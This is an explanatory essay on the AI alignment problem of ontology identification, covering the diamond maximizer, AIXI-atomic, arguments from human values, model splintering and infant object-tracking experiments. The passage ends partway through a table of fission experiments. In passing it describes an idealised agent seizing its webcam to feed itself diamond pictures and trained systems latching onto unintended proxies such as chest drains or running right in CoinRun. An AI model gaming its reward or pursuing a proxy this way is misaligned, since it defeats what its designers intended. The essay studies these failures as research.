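# Human Concepts Outside Familiar Cases, as Evidence about Ontology Identification

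## What is ontology identification, and why look at people?

Ontology identification is the problem of tying an artificial agent's goal to the things in the world its designers intend, such as diamonds, dogs or people, so that the tie holds as the agent learns more and its picture of the world changes. An agent needs such a picture to act, and its ontology is the set of kinds of things and properties it builds the picture from. The problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial agents pursue the goals their designers intend.

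People seem to manage something of this kind. A child who loves a dog loves the animal and not just the sight of it, and still loves it after learning in biology class that dogs are made of cells. Some alignment researchers take this as evidence that the problem has a solution, and that the solution can be studied. The strength of this evidence depends on how well human concepts work outside the conditions in which people learned them.

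### The diamond maximizer

The standard example comes from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site about alignment written largely by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. The task is to specify a program that would turn as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. The program has unlimited computing power, meets no other agents like itself, and runs on a processor outside the world it acts on, so it never has to reason about itself as a physical object. These assumptions set aside other open problems. Diamond is the goal because, unlike friendship or fairness, it looks easy to define: the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

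Two difficulties remain. The designers may not know what the world is ultimately made of, which Arbital calls the "unknown substrate". A carbon atom's nucleus has six protons, protons consist of quarks, and something undiscovered may lie beneath quarks. Even if the designers know exactly what a diamond is, they may not know where to find diamonds inside the agent's model of the world. This second difficulty is the "unknown representation".

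The problem of representation is clearest in AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. Its limited version, AIXI-tl, considers every program shorter than *l* bits that runs in less than time *t*, and gives most weight to those that best predict what its sensors will register after each of its actions. Suppose the sensor is a webcam. The designers know what each program's output means, because it has to match the bits the webcam sends, but they know nothing about the inside of the program. Even if it contained a model of the surroundings that was correct down to the atom, there would be no general rule for getting a count of diamonds out of it. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds doesn't solve this, since the agent could seize the webcam and show it pictures.

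So let the designers fix the representation by hand. Imagine that they know the atomic physics of about 1900 and have never heard of nuclei. Every hypothesis open to their agent, which Arbital calls AIXI-atomic, is a universe of classical atoms. Carbon is an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Measuring diamond is now trivial: count the type-6 objects whose list holds exactly four other type-6 objects. The agent takes the action *a* with the highest value of

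Σₕ P(h | observations) × D(h, a)

where *h* runs over the atomic universes, P is the probability of each one given what the agent has observed, and D is the amount of diamond that universe would contain if the agent did *a*.

The hypotheses do not include the real universe, which has nuclei and quantum effects that the agent's experiments will eventually detect. A sensible chemist who made these discoveries would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and would go on counting them. Arbital calls the task of getting an agent to do the same the utility rebinding problem, and offers no candidate formula for solving it. "Utility" here means the function that scores outcomes. AIXI-atomic does not rebind its utility this way. The simplest universe of classical atoms that fits the quantum data contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the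 results to the webcam. The agent therefore concludes that it is watching a simulation and tries to maximize diamond in the atomic universe outside. Its behavior in our universe is hard to predict.

More evidence will not fix this, because a universe made of quarks has probability zero and so adds nothing to the formula's sum. The agent would make the same choices if the designers had let it believe in quarks but had given every quark universe the same fixed score, whatever the agent did there. Those universes would add the same amount to the value of every action. So an agent that cannot believe in quarks behaves just like one that does not care what happens in a quark universe, even if its predictions about the webcam are excellent.

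According to Arbital, the problem starts long before an agent discovers new physics. A realistic agent would model an aeroplane in terms of wings when doing aerodynamics and atoms when doing chemistry, with some way of moving between the levels. Such an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds well before it learns anything new about what they are made of. A goal written in terms of the old representation could then no longer pick out diamonds.

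The article sketches some remedies. Designers might restrict the agent's hypotheses to a readable language of objects, causes and categories. They could then search for diamond by description, looking for things bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement, or by cause, looking for whatever produces pictures of diamonds. If several candidates fit, the agent could ask its programmers. But it would have to identify its programmers, and if its goal describes them as creatures made of carbon atoms while its latest theory contains only quantum fields, it faces the same problem again.

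### Theory shift and case shift

A concept's grounding is its connection to the things in the world that it is about. This connection breaks in these stories. Two quite different kinds of change can strain it.

A theory shift is a change in what one believes things are made of or how they work, while the cases to be judged stay the same. For example, learning about atomic nuclei changes what a ring's owner believes about the stone in it, but not the answer to "is this a diamond?" AIXI-atomic fails at a theory shift.

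A case shift is a change in the cases themselves, after which features that used to occur together no longer always do. For example, an agent might have seen only diamonds made of ordinary carbon-12, and then encounter a stone made of carbon-14. The new atoms form the same kind of chemical bonds, but they are heavier because each has two extra neutrons. Until now, every stone whose atoms bonded like carbon also had atoms of carbon's usual weight. The agent has to decide whether the bonding, the weight or both mattered, and even knowing everything about neutrons might not help it decide.

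The two shifts are easy to confuse, because a new theory often draws attention to cases that nobody had thought about. Arbital discusses carbon-14 as a case that a diamond maximizer would have to face after discovering nuclear physics, and gives the chimpanzee as a human parallel. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Learning that minds have parts draws attention to the chimpanzee, whose brain has a similar design but a smaller frontal cortex, and which is capable of empathy and planning but lacks recursive language (the kind that nests phrases inside phrases). People can know all of this and still disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees. Anyone who redefines the concept of a person in terms of brain regions has taken a position on that question, perhaps without noticing.

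The article therefore suggests that a formal solution may need one part that carries the goal over to the clear cases, so that the agent at least goes on valuing carbon-12, and another that spots the borderline cases and asks someone about them. This distinction also matters when studying people, since a person could be very good at one part and poor at the other.

### The argument from the human case

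The Arbital article mostly treats people as another case of the problem. Besides the chimpanzee, it describes the anguish some people feel on being told that reality is only atoms and the void. It attributes this anguish to evolved desires that depend on the brain's built-in way of representing other people. A description in terms of atoms doesn't trigger those desires. In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope instead saw people as a working example of a solution. Turner wrote the essay that made the case, and credited Pope with the habit of asking how people already deal with any given alignment problem.

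They first argue that a very specific research question deserves attention only if some evidence singles it out from the many others one could ask. Turner compared the proposals for AIXI to a friend who hears that you have lost your phone and suggests looking at an exact latitude and longitude. The phone could be there, but you have no evidence for that spot. Similarly, nothing guarantees that "how could a variant of AIXI-tl be made to value diamonds?" has a compact answer, or any answer.

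Some people care about diamonds. Turner, for example, reported that he was weakly attracted to the idea of owning some. The argument doesn't depend on diamonds, since people also care about dogs and about one another. So some minds with quite limited computing power value things in the world and not only their own sensations. Because these minds exist, there must be a true causal explanation of how a genome and an environment produce a mind that values real objects. Nobody can give that explanation yet, but we know there is one, whereas no such explanation has to exist for AIXI.

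Turner also thought that the reward signals hard-wired by the genome are probably crude, such as a circuit that responds to a certain carbohydrate, rather than circuitry that scans the brain for thoughts about diamonds and rewards them. He illustrated this with a fable in which an alien visitor mentions that its people dealt with alignment some time ago by training computers made of protein, using crude rewards defined over sensor readings. They never learned to read the computers' internal models and did not need to. The visitor has forgotten the details but can leave a few billion specimens behind. The specimens stand for human beings, and Turner thought that many alignment researchers ought to make examining them their top priority.

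If he was right about the crude rewards, human development leads people to value real objects without anyone first having to find those objects in a person's model of the world. The designers of a diamond-seeking AIXI-tl are stuck at that step, because they do not know how the agent's model represents diamonds.

The argument also depends on a forecast. Turner expected the first artificial general intelligence to acquire its values in a way far closer to human learning within a lifetime than to anything in AIXI. Someone could reject this forecast and still accept that the human mechanism exists, but the mechanism might then be less useful to an engineer.

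Turner and Pope then proposed a mechanism, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, summarised in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). In this theory, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. Over time these thoughts become a standing influence on decisions in similar situations, which the theory calls a shard. The person comes to care about the friendship, even though the reward responds to something seen. The argument from the human case would hold even if shard theory were wrong in every detail, because that argument's conclusion is only that some mechanism exists.

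Turner's conclusion is modest. He hoped researchers could understand the principles well enough to build with them. One defender of his essay compared this to flight: no bird can lift a ton, but aircraft that rely on the same aerodynamics can. Turner did not argue that because alignment "works" between people and dogs, it will work for something a little cleverer than people. The alien in his essay explicitly refuses to guarantee that the method carries over to higher intelligence or to other kinds of machine. Turner also granted that human values might be too messy to understand for now, in which case he wanted researchers to return to them with each new insight into how learning works.

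He also did not mean the essay as a general case against ontology identification, and he added a note saying so after an exchange with a critic. He objected to an unsupported jump from wanting an AI that cares about a simple object to studying ontology identification for AIXI-tl in particular. He wrote that there might be good reasons to study it. He did find the framing unattractive in some ways, but for separate reasons that the essay did not argue for.

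The essay does not distinguish human successes by the kind of change involved. The dog owner who learns about cells has handled a theory shift, which is little evidence of how the same person would handle a case shift. The argument does not yet rule out the objection that people are the easy case.

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 are more hopeful about finding human concepts inside machines than about guaranteeing that a machine's goals will stay attached to those concepts. In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) point to apparent human concepts inside today's neural networks and offer conditions under which a concept is sure to translate between ontologies. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) still treats the question of which concepts are natural for any mind to use as the main bottleneck, with the next step unknown. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic expected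 AIs to have human-like representations that their motives could draw on, but thought it plausible that the motives would still be alien. *Constituting What Counts* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the view that human and machine pictures of the world do not align automatically.

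## Why might success in everyday cases prove little?

The owner in the last section's example loves an animal that looks like a dog, behaves like a dog and has dogs for parents. She has never had to decide which of these matters, because she has never met an animal with only some of them. Someone could accept everything Turner and Pope say about people like her and still doubt that she is much of a guide to artificial agents. The reasoning goes like this:

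1. People's concepts are reliably grounded only in their familiar range, that is, in cases where the features that usually go with a concept still occur together.
2. The designers of a powerful agent need its goal to stay attached to the right things outside that range.
3. Success inside the range is weak evidence of success outside it.
4. So the human case is weak evidence that ontology identification has a solution.

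The conclusion doesn't follow without the third step, which is easy to leave out. A bridge that carries cars every day will probably carry a slightly heavier car tomorrow, so anyone who makes this argument needs a reason to think that concepts are less dependable than bridges.

### People as the easy case

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, raised the objection in reply to Turner's essay. He agreed that whatever the brain does is worth studying. But he thought ontology identification could be close to trivial in the best case and very hard in the worst, and that people happen to be the easy case. He thought people get by with about the crudest method that works often enough, while alignment researchers want one that holds up under any conditions.

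Turner had complained that the AIXI framing leaves out people, the only minds known to care about real objects. Gao answered that people do fit the framing. In his view, human success looks like the result of searching AIXI-tl's programs for a diamond concept and finding one without special precautions.

Gao also described how a crude search might succeed in a brain, though he didn't expect his example to be literally true. Suppose the genome stored a handful of pictures of trees. Once the brain had grown, some built-in process could find the neuron that responded most strongly to those pictures and connect a feeling to it. The pictures would only need to identify the concept of a tree roughly, without marking where trees end and shrubs begin. He thought this might explain why so many things people care about become unclear in odd cases, since the examples that mattered to our ancestors never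 fixed a sharp boundary.

This is a conjecture about the brain, and Turner didn't accept it. He asked how Gao knew that the human method was crude, and he put the chance that stored pointers of this kind explain a large part of human mental life at roughly 4 to 8 percent. But the objection doesn't depend on this conjecture, as long as nobody has seen the human mechanism, whatever it is, work outside familiar conditions.

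Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford before joining the company Aligned AI, strongly disagreed with the idea that people maintain their values across changes like the arrival of reliable contraception. Before it, enjoying sex and having children mostly went together. Contraception separated them, and many people kept the first without the second. Most people now regard this as faithful to what people had always wanted. Armstrong pointed out that a survey from before contraception would have produced very mixed answers, and that some people still object today. He suspected that people look back at whatever they kept and call it their true values. He accepted, though, that they preserve something and adjust the rest, with some skill and many failings.

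Turner disputed the example because he thought the two desires probably grew out of different histories of reward, in which case there was never a single value to split. Armstrong's point about hindsight is still a good one. If only the people who made a choice judge it, they will tend to report that their values stayed intact, and it is hard to see what could prove them wrong.

We also have reason to expect an artificial agent to leave the familiar range more often than people do. Arbital's diamond maximizer would try to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, so it would handle matter in conditions no jeweller has met. Searching for the highest score also tends to steer an agent toward strange cases, beyond those it meets by chance. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity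 tends to collapse once people use it for control. Selecting by a proxy for a goal selects partly for the goal and partly for the difference between the proxy and the goal. If some things look like diamond but aren't, a powerful search for things that look like diamond is likely to find them.

### How experience leaves a concept open

Suppose people have noticed only three yes-or-no features of dogs: whether an animal has dogs for parents, whether it looks like a dog, and whether it behaves like one. These features can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. In everyday life they always occur together, so people see only two of the eight combinations, animals with all three features and animals with none.

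A rule for using the word "dog" has to give a yes or a no for each of the eight combinations, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Experience settles two of the answers. The other six are free, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit everything that anyone has ever seen. Three of them appear in the last columns here:

| Case | Dog parents | Looks | Behavior | Rule: parents | Rule: looks | Rule: any two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
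| Ordinary dog | yes | yes | yes | dog | dog | dog |
| Ordinary cat | no | no | no | not a dog | not a dog | not a dog |
| Convincing robot dog | no | yes | yes | not a dog | dog | dog |
| Puppy engineered to look like a cat | yes | no | yes | dog | not a dog | dog |
| Puppy engineered to look and act like a cat | yes | no | no | dog | not a dog | not a dog |

For each of the six unseen combinations, 32 of the surviving rules give the answer yes and 32 give no. Seeing another million ordinary dogs would not eliminate any of these rules. A decision on one of the unseen combinations would halve the number of rules, and it would take decisions on all six to leave only one.

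Real learners prefer simple rules, and most of the 64 are bizarre, but this preference doesn't settle how to judge the unseen combinations. The rules that go by parents alone, by looks alone and by behavior alone are about equally simple, and they never all agree on an unseen combination, because every such combination is a mixture of yes and no.

This is the missing reason to think that concepts are less dependable than bridges. A person using any of the 64 rules would look competent in everyday life, so her competence there can't show which rule she has, or whether she has settled on one at all. A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* makes the same point about machines. If two possible situations share every easy, labelled case but differ in the correct answer to one new case, a method that sees only the labelled cases can't be right about the new case in both.

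Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) gives a real-world example. Which countries are happiest depends on what pollsters ask. When they ask people to rate their lives on a scale from the worst possible to the best possible, Scandinavian countries rank highest. When they ask how much positive emotion people feel, Latin American countries rank highest, and when they ask how meaningful life is, African countries do.

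Alexander doesn't conclude that happiness is an empty notion. Everyone agrees that a millionaire who spends his days hiking and playing with his children is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. A child learns the word from cases like these, in which satisfaction, good feeling and meaning all go together, so the cases don't determine which of the three she has learned to call happiness. But if she is asked to compare a Finn who has plenty of satisfaction and little positive emotion with a Costa Rican who has the reverse, she will have an opinion about which is happier, and another child may have the opposite opinion. Both children put Costa Rica above North Korea, and they might agree on 99.9% of all such questions and never discover that their concepts differ.

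The essay gives two pictures of how this happens. The one in its title is about imperfect correlation. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Someone with good measurements could notice this mismatch even among ordinary people. The other picture is the San Francisco Bay Area's rail map. Several lines share the same route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but beyond that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. A passenger who has only travelled the shared stretch can't tell from her journeys which line she is on. The 64 rules are like the rail lines, so collecting more everyday data doesn't help.

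Alexander is mainly writing about morality. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they recommend very different futures for an all-powerful humanity. He intuitively wants to follow all of these moral systems at once, so when they disagree, each one feels awful to him. On this account, a person can be unable to answer a strange question even if she isn't missing any knowledge, because she never chose between the systems.

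The essay illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it, and Alexander admits that he doesn't know how children learn words. One reader also questioned whether anybody has to leave the familiar cases where moral views agree, and wanted to steer the world toward conditions in which familiar morality works, then widen those conditions gradually. Armstrong has similarly said that nobody needs to work out how to treat a race of willing slaves if nobody ever creates one, and that a few modest extensions of present values might be enough. This is a serious reply to the claim that an agent's goals must hold up in very strange cases, but it works better for a cautious agent with limited tasks than for one rebuilding the universe.

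### Model splintering

Armstrong calls the general phenomenon model splintering. Franklin and colleagues define it as what happens when the correlated features behind a label stop occurring together, so that the label no longer applies as well. Their standard example is the concept of death, which doctors had to revise once a stopped heart no longer meant the end of a life. The remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend the concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Franklin and colleagues hold that every human concept outside mathematics is a collection of correlated features, and so can splinter. That claim is much broader than their examples can support, but if it is even roughly right, there are cases outside the familiar range of nearly every concept people care about.

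There are well-documented cases in machine learning. Franklin and colleagues describe a medical classifier that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to recognise chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. They also describe agents trained on a simple platform game, CoinRun, with the coin always at the far right. When experimenters moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right. In both cases, at least two rules fitted the training data, and the system learned an unintended one.

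Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” models* use an invented example that Yudkowsky introduced. A factory sorts "bleggs", which are blue, furry, egg-shaped objects that glow in the dark and contain vanadium, from "rubes", which are red, smooth cubes that don't glow and contain palladium. Then a red, furry, egg-shaped object arrives that doesn't glow and contains vanadium. The workers have seen only two of the 32 possible combinations of these five features. Each of the other 30 could be classed as either a blegg or a rube, so 2³⁰ rules, more than a billion, fit everything the workers have seen.

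Noticing a new feature does not by itself cause splintering. If the workers learn to tell pure red from reddish purple, and every reddish-purple object is still a smooth, dark cube, every sensible way of counting rubes still gives the same total. Splintering begins with an object that mixes the two sets of features.

In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes how a machine could handle training examples that fit more than one rule. His company built a test from photographs of faces, in which every smiling face had the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling one had "sad". The machine then gets unlabelled photographs, some of which have the wrong word for the expression. From these it can tell that expression and text are separate features, and it should produce a candidate rule for each. It can't tell from the photographs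 which rule the designers wanted. Armstrong thinks it is harder to get the right rule among the candidates than to pick it out afterwards.

He told Filan that splinterings lie on a continuum, from the question of whether a repainted car is still a car to a complete change of ontology. This puts theory shifts and case shifts on the same scale, which may suit an engineer who hopes to handle both with the same tools. It is risky when the evidence comes from people, because we could mistake the dog owner's success with cells for evidence of what she would do about the robot.

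### How much should everyday success change our minds?

"Weak evidence" can be made more exact. How far an observation should move someone depends on how much more likely it is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. Let S be the claim that ontology identification is solvable, and E the observation that people succeed in everyday cases. Then Bayes' rule gives

P(S | E) = P(E | S) P(S) / [P(E | S) P(S) + P(E | not S) P(not S)]

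S is the claim that some method keeps a goal attached to the intended things even in very unfamiliar cases. Its starting probability here is 0.50. The other numbers below are invented and only illustrate the reasoning.

| Observation | Probability if S is true | Probability if S is false | New probability of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| People succeed in everyday cases | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| People agree on successes in new cases | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
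| People do not | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Everyday success hardly changes the estimate because, given these numbers, it was likely whether or not the hypothesis is true. Evidence from unfamiliar cases could raise or lower the estimate a lot. So someone who wants to learn from people should look at how they handle unfamiliar cases, provided those cases have right answers for people to agree on.

The first row depends almost entirely on the 0.80. The 64 rules are a reason to set it high, because if all of them work in everyday life, people would do well there even if no method worked anywhere else. Turner could answer that minds don't choose rules at random, and that whatever lets a person care about a real dog at all probably does more than pass everyday tests. If the figure is 0.30 instead, everyday success raises the probability of S to 0.76, slightly more than agreed success in new cases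 did. The disagreement between Turner and Gao is largely about this number, which nobody has measured.

The result also depends on what "solvable" means. The weakest version of the claim is that some physically possible mind can have a goal about real things under everyday conditions. People are such minds, and their everyday success would be impossible if this version were false, so observing it raises the probability of the claim from 0.50 to 1. This result is nontrivial because nobody knows how to give AIXI-tl a goal about even an ordinary diamond.

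A stronger version of the claim is that a goal can survive a theory shift. Everyday life provides some evidence for this, as in the example of the dog owner's biology class. The version in the table is stronger still, and everyday success is weak evidence for it unless one already believes that the human mechanism works beyond everyday cases. An engineer would also want a method that people can discover and build in time.

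Turner's conclusion requires only the weakest version and his forecast about how artificial minds will acquire their values, so the objection does not undermine his research proposal. It does weaken the more optimistic inference from human success that the hard version of the problem must have a solution.

### What counts as familiar?

Every case is new in some respect, so the familiar range has no clear boundary. A dog seen today is alive on a date when no dog has been alive before. If any new feature can splinter a concept, then every concept splinters every day. Filan put this difficulty to Armstrong using the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that grows longer practically every day. Suppose that Filan has always wanted his bank balance to be high. All his past behavior fits that wish, but it fits equally well with wanting a high balance until the blockchain reaches a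 certain length and a low one after that.

Philosophers have long known versions of this problem. In the mid-twentieth century, Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. So past emeralds support the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue exactly as well as they support the prediction that those emeralds will be green. Objecting that the definition of "grue" mentions a date doesn't help, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

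Saul Kripke's 1982 version is about meaning. In his example, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so she should have answered 5. Everything she has done before fits both operations. More schooling would not remove the problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out, people are finite and there will always be numbers they have never dealt with. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic concludes that no fact about her behavior, her mind or her social life determines what she meant.

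The teaching handout *rule following* sets out three objections to the natural answer that she meant plus because she was disposed to add. The first is that her dispositions cover only finitely many sums. The second is that she has no disposition to give any answer for enormous numbers. The third is that she could never make a mistake if her dispositions determined what she meant. Philosophers are still proposing solutions, which Reiland surveys in *Rule-Following II*.

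This is awkward for the argument from the familiar range, because quus is one more rule that fits past experience, like the 64 rules for dogs. If the existence of such rules were enough alone to make everyday success worthless as evidence about new cases, nobody would have good evidence about tomorrow's emeralds or the next sum, so the argument proves too much. To avoid this, its defender needs some measure of similarity by which the next sum is close enough to past sums but the robot dog isn't close enough to past dogs.

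Armstrong met the same obstacle in defining splintering formally. A rule that counts all red objects agrees with a rule that counts all red objects except one particular new one, until that object is added. If both rules are allowed, adding a single ordinary rube (a red cube) splinters the concept. So he restricted the definition to "natural" ways of carrying a rule over to a new model, where naturalness depends partly on simplicity. He acknowledged that this left the definition quite vague.

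Armstrong also told Filan that candidate rules should be penalized for complexity and should fit with what else is known about human values, which don't generally reverse themselves for no reason. He added that people have preferences about their own preferences, and would say no if asked whether they would like their values to flip when the blockchain gets longer. Filan asked why a cautious average over "I want it high" and "I want it low" wouldn't produce complete indifference. Armstrong conceded that the problem was exactly analogous to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Filan suggested that solving it would take a prior, a starting judgment about which concepts are more likely.

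The best reply to the charge of proving too much builds on this. People do share such a prior, however they came by it, and it is strong enough to rule out grue, quus and the blockchain. No one who learns addition hesitates when a number reaches 57. The argument about the familiar range can take this prior for granted, because it is about human concepts and isn't meant to refute every sceptic. Its further claim is that the prior doesn't settle some cases. For example, a normal person might decide whether the convincing robot is a dog by its parentage, or by how it looks and acts. A case lies outside the familiar range when features that people already treat as relevant support different answers, so a change of date alone doesn't put a case outside it.

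To decide whether a case is familiar, one has to list the relevant features and check whether they still occur together before asking anyone for a verdict. If "familiar" just meant "where people agree", the claim that people agree in familiar cases would be true by definition, and testing it would tell us nothing.

The reply also raises a problem for each side. A machine might not share the human prior. Gao expected powerful AIs to use concepts that seem strange to us, because many human concepts suit minds with human limits. People treat a coin toss as chance because they can't calculate the spin and the air currents, and a mind that could might have little use for the idea. Such a mind might also see a large difference where people see none. Designers who rely on its sense of which cases are "the same sort" would then be relying on the thing they were trying to secure.

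The sceptic cannot assume a sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar cases. Without instruction, people correctly apply their concepts to endlessly many cases that nobody has seen before, such as larger sums, new breeds of dog and diamonds from newly opened mines. This success is evidence about the mechanism behind it. Familiarity is also a matter of degree, because features that usually occur together can separate a little or completely, and more of them can separate at once. Everyday success is therefore good evidence about cases just beyond everyday life, but it becomes weaker evidence as more of the features that people rely on stop occurring together.

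## Where do people keep track of objects, and where do they lose them?

The last section's argument began with the claim that people's concepts are reliably grounded only in their familiar range. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim, and most of their experiments study how people tell whether the thing in front of them is the same one as before. The dog owner uses this ability when she collects her dog from a kennel and would refuse another of the same breed. In *Infants' metaphysics*, Xu and Carey (1996) use the philosophers' word "sortal" for a concept that tells people how to count things of a kind and how to identify one of them again. "Dog" is a sortal, but "sand" isn't, because nobody can say how many sands there are on a beach. A diamond maximizer could manage without sortals because it only needs the total amount of diamond. These experiments are therefore more relevant to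 caring about a particular dog or relative than to wanting diamonds.

### What infants expect of objects

Infants can't yet recognise most kinds of object, so whatever lets them pick out objects must be quite general. Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, proposed four principles: an object holds together as it moves (cohesion), stays separate from other objects (boundedness), keeps its shape (rigidity), and affects other objects only by touching them (no action at a distance). According to Van de Walle and colleagues (1998), young infants also expect an object to follow an unbroken path (continuity) and not to pass through other objects (solidity). Experimenters usually test such expectations by timing how long infants look at an event, and treat longer looking as a sign that the event was unexpected.

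Infants sometimes apply these principles to things that aren't solid objects. Van de Walle and colleagues found that infants expected shadows to follow them, although shadows don't move like solid objects. Infants make this mistake even though shadows are common.

Huntley-Fenner, Carey and Solimando (2002), in *Objects are individuals but stuff doesn’t count*, compared objects with sand. They tested 46 eight-month-olds, each with one of three materials: a rigid, low cone coated in sand, which looked exactly like a pile of sand when at rest; a lump of soft toy putty in sand-coloured cloth; or real sand. Every infant handled the material for 30 seconds before the test. Then an experimenter lowered one item onto a small stage, raised a screen to hide it, and lowered a second item behind the screen. With real sand, the experimenter poured two piles instead. When the screen was removed, the stage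 held either two items, the correct number, or only one.

An infant who has kept track should look longer than usual at the single item. Infants in the rigid group did, looking at one cone for an average of 3.6 seconds in the baseline trials and 4.8 in the test. Their average for two cones fell from 5.0 seconds to 3.6. There was no reliable change with putty or sand.

Perhaps these infants thought the second portion had merged with the first. The experimenters therefore tested 47 new infants with two separate screens, one for each item. The table shows how many infants preferred the single item more strongly in the test than in the baseline trials.

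| Material | One screen | Two screens |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid cone | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Flexible putty | 8 of 14 | 12 of 16 |
| Sand | 6 of 16 | 6 of 15 |

Separate screens helped infants keep track of the putty but not the sand. Infants saw sand pour behind a screen, and did not look longer when the screen came away and the sand was gone. Appearance can't explain this, because a pile of sand and a sand-covered cone look the same. But the groups were small and the result for the cone with two screens was borderline (p = 0.06), so the pattern is more convincing than any single result in the table.

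Infants do know something about sand. Huntley-Fenner and colleagues cite an earlier finding that infants look longer if someone pours sand into a closed container and it comes out at the other end. In *Infants Make Quantity Discriminations for Substances*, Hespos, Dora and colleagues (2012) showed infants the same thing until they lost interest and then changed it, a method called habituation. Their first experiment, with 88 infants, found that infants can register changes in substances. But infants seem to lose track of the particular portion. This would be a problem for a mind that cared about one pile of sand, though a mind that wanted a certain amount could still do well.

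Infants can also lose track of an object when it is taken apart. Huntley-Fenner and colleagues describe an experiment by Chiang and Wynn in which eight-month-olds kept track of pyramids of blocks that stayed whole, but lost track of a pyramid if they had seen someone take it apart and rebuild it. Cheries reported in *Some surprising limits on infants' persisting object representations* that even splitting an object in half interferes with infants' ability to track it. In 2008, he and his colleagues found that infants lost count of crackers when one of them split.

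These experiments mostly measure what surprises infants, but a mind with a goal has to act on its expectations. In *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, Hood, Carey and Prasada turned the looking experiments into search tasks for 153 two-year-olds. In one task, a hidden shelf blocked a falling ball. The children first searched where they had seen the ball land in earlier trials without the shelf. So we can't infer that an infant who looks longer at an impossible event could use the same knowledge to find something she wanted.

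### Following moving shapes

Adults also track solid objects better than things that pour. In *Attentive Tracking of Objects Versus Substances*, vanMarle and Scholl (2003) asked adults to follow several moving items on a screen at once. Some items moved as objects do, and others poured from place to place. According to a review in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* by De Freitas and Rips (2024), adults found it much harder to follow items that broke up into particles than items that held together.

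Cacchione and colleagues (2014) tested whether language affects how well people track substances. They compared speakers of Swiss German, whose grammar distinguishes objects from substances, with speakers of Japanese, whose grammar doesn't. They found no advantage for Japanese speakers in tracking substances and concluded that giving priority to objects is universal.

Splitting has a milder effect on adults than on infants. If a letter appears briefly on a moving object, people usually recognise it faster when it reappears on the same object than on a different one. In 2004, Mitroff, Scholl and Wynn tested whether this advantage survives when the object splits in two. According to De Freitas and Rips, the advantage shrank, which suggests that splitting weakens the connection between the original object and the two that result, without always destroying it.

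These experiments show limits of attention. They are weak evidence about what people would count as the same thing after some thought, because everything happens within seconds and people have little time to think. An adult who loses track of one of the pouring items still knows that it is somewhere on the screen. Similarly, the dog owner doesn't watch her dog continuously, but she doesn't doubt which dog is hers after it spends a week in a kennel.

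### Copied toys and divided travellers

Psychologists study considered judgments by telling people about strange cases and asking what they think. With children, they can sometimes stage the case. *Cognitive Metaphysics* describes an experiment, apparently Hood and Bloom's from 2008, in which children aged three to six brought their favorite toy animal to a laboratory. The children watched a "duplication machine" copy other things, such as a green block of wood. After their toy went in, many children chose the toy they believed was the original. Some were too frightened to let their toy go into the machine at all.

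The children had never seen a perfect copy of a toy, so a toy's looks and its history had always identified the same object. When a copy had the same looks but a different history, most children went by history. This is evidence against the claim that people's concepts work only in familiar cases. But a child might have suspected that the copy wasn't quite as good. The choice shows a strong attachment to one particular toy, but it is less clear what principle the child was following.

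The toy is also easy in one respect, because one of the two candidates was there all along. In fission, one person or object splits into two, each with an equal claim to be the original. Suppose a person O splits into A and B. Identity is transitive, so if O = A and O = B, then A = B. But A and B can sit in different rooms and think different thoughts, so they are two people, and O can't be identical to both.

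Many philosophers assumed that this restriction is part of the ordinary concept of a person. Weaver and Turri (2018), in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, tested the assumption in six experiments. In the first, a man named Derek steps into a "Quantum Teletransporter" on Earth. The machine scans him and rebuilds him on Venus, where his wife hugs the man who steps out, and at the same moment on Mars, where his mother does the same. Derek's house on Earth is now empty. Participants chose the best description of who hugged whom and then said where Derek was. Here are the results of all six experiments:

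| Story | Participants | Derek did both things | Derek was in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| He visits his wife and his mother | 100 | 70% | 56% |
| Surgeons put half his brain in each of two new bodies | 101 | 73% | 51% |
| He fetches clothes, or his children, from two planets | 101 | 78% | 81% |
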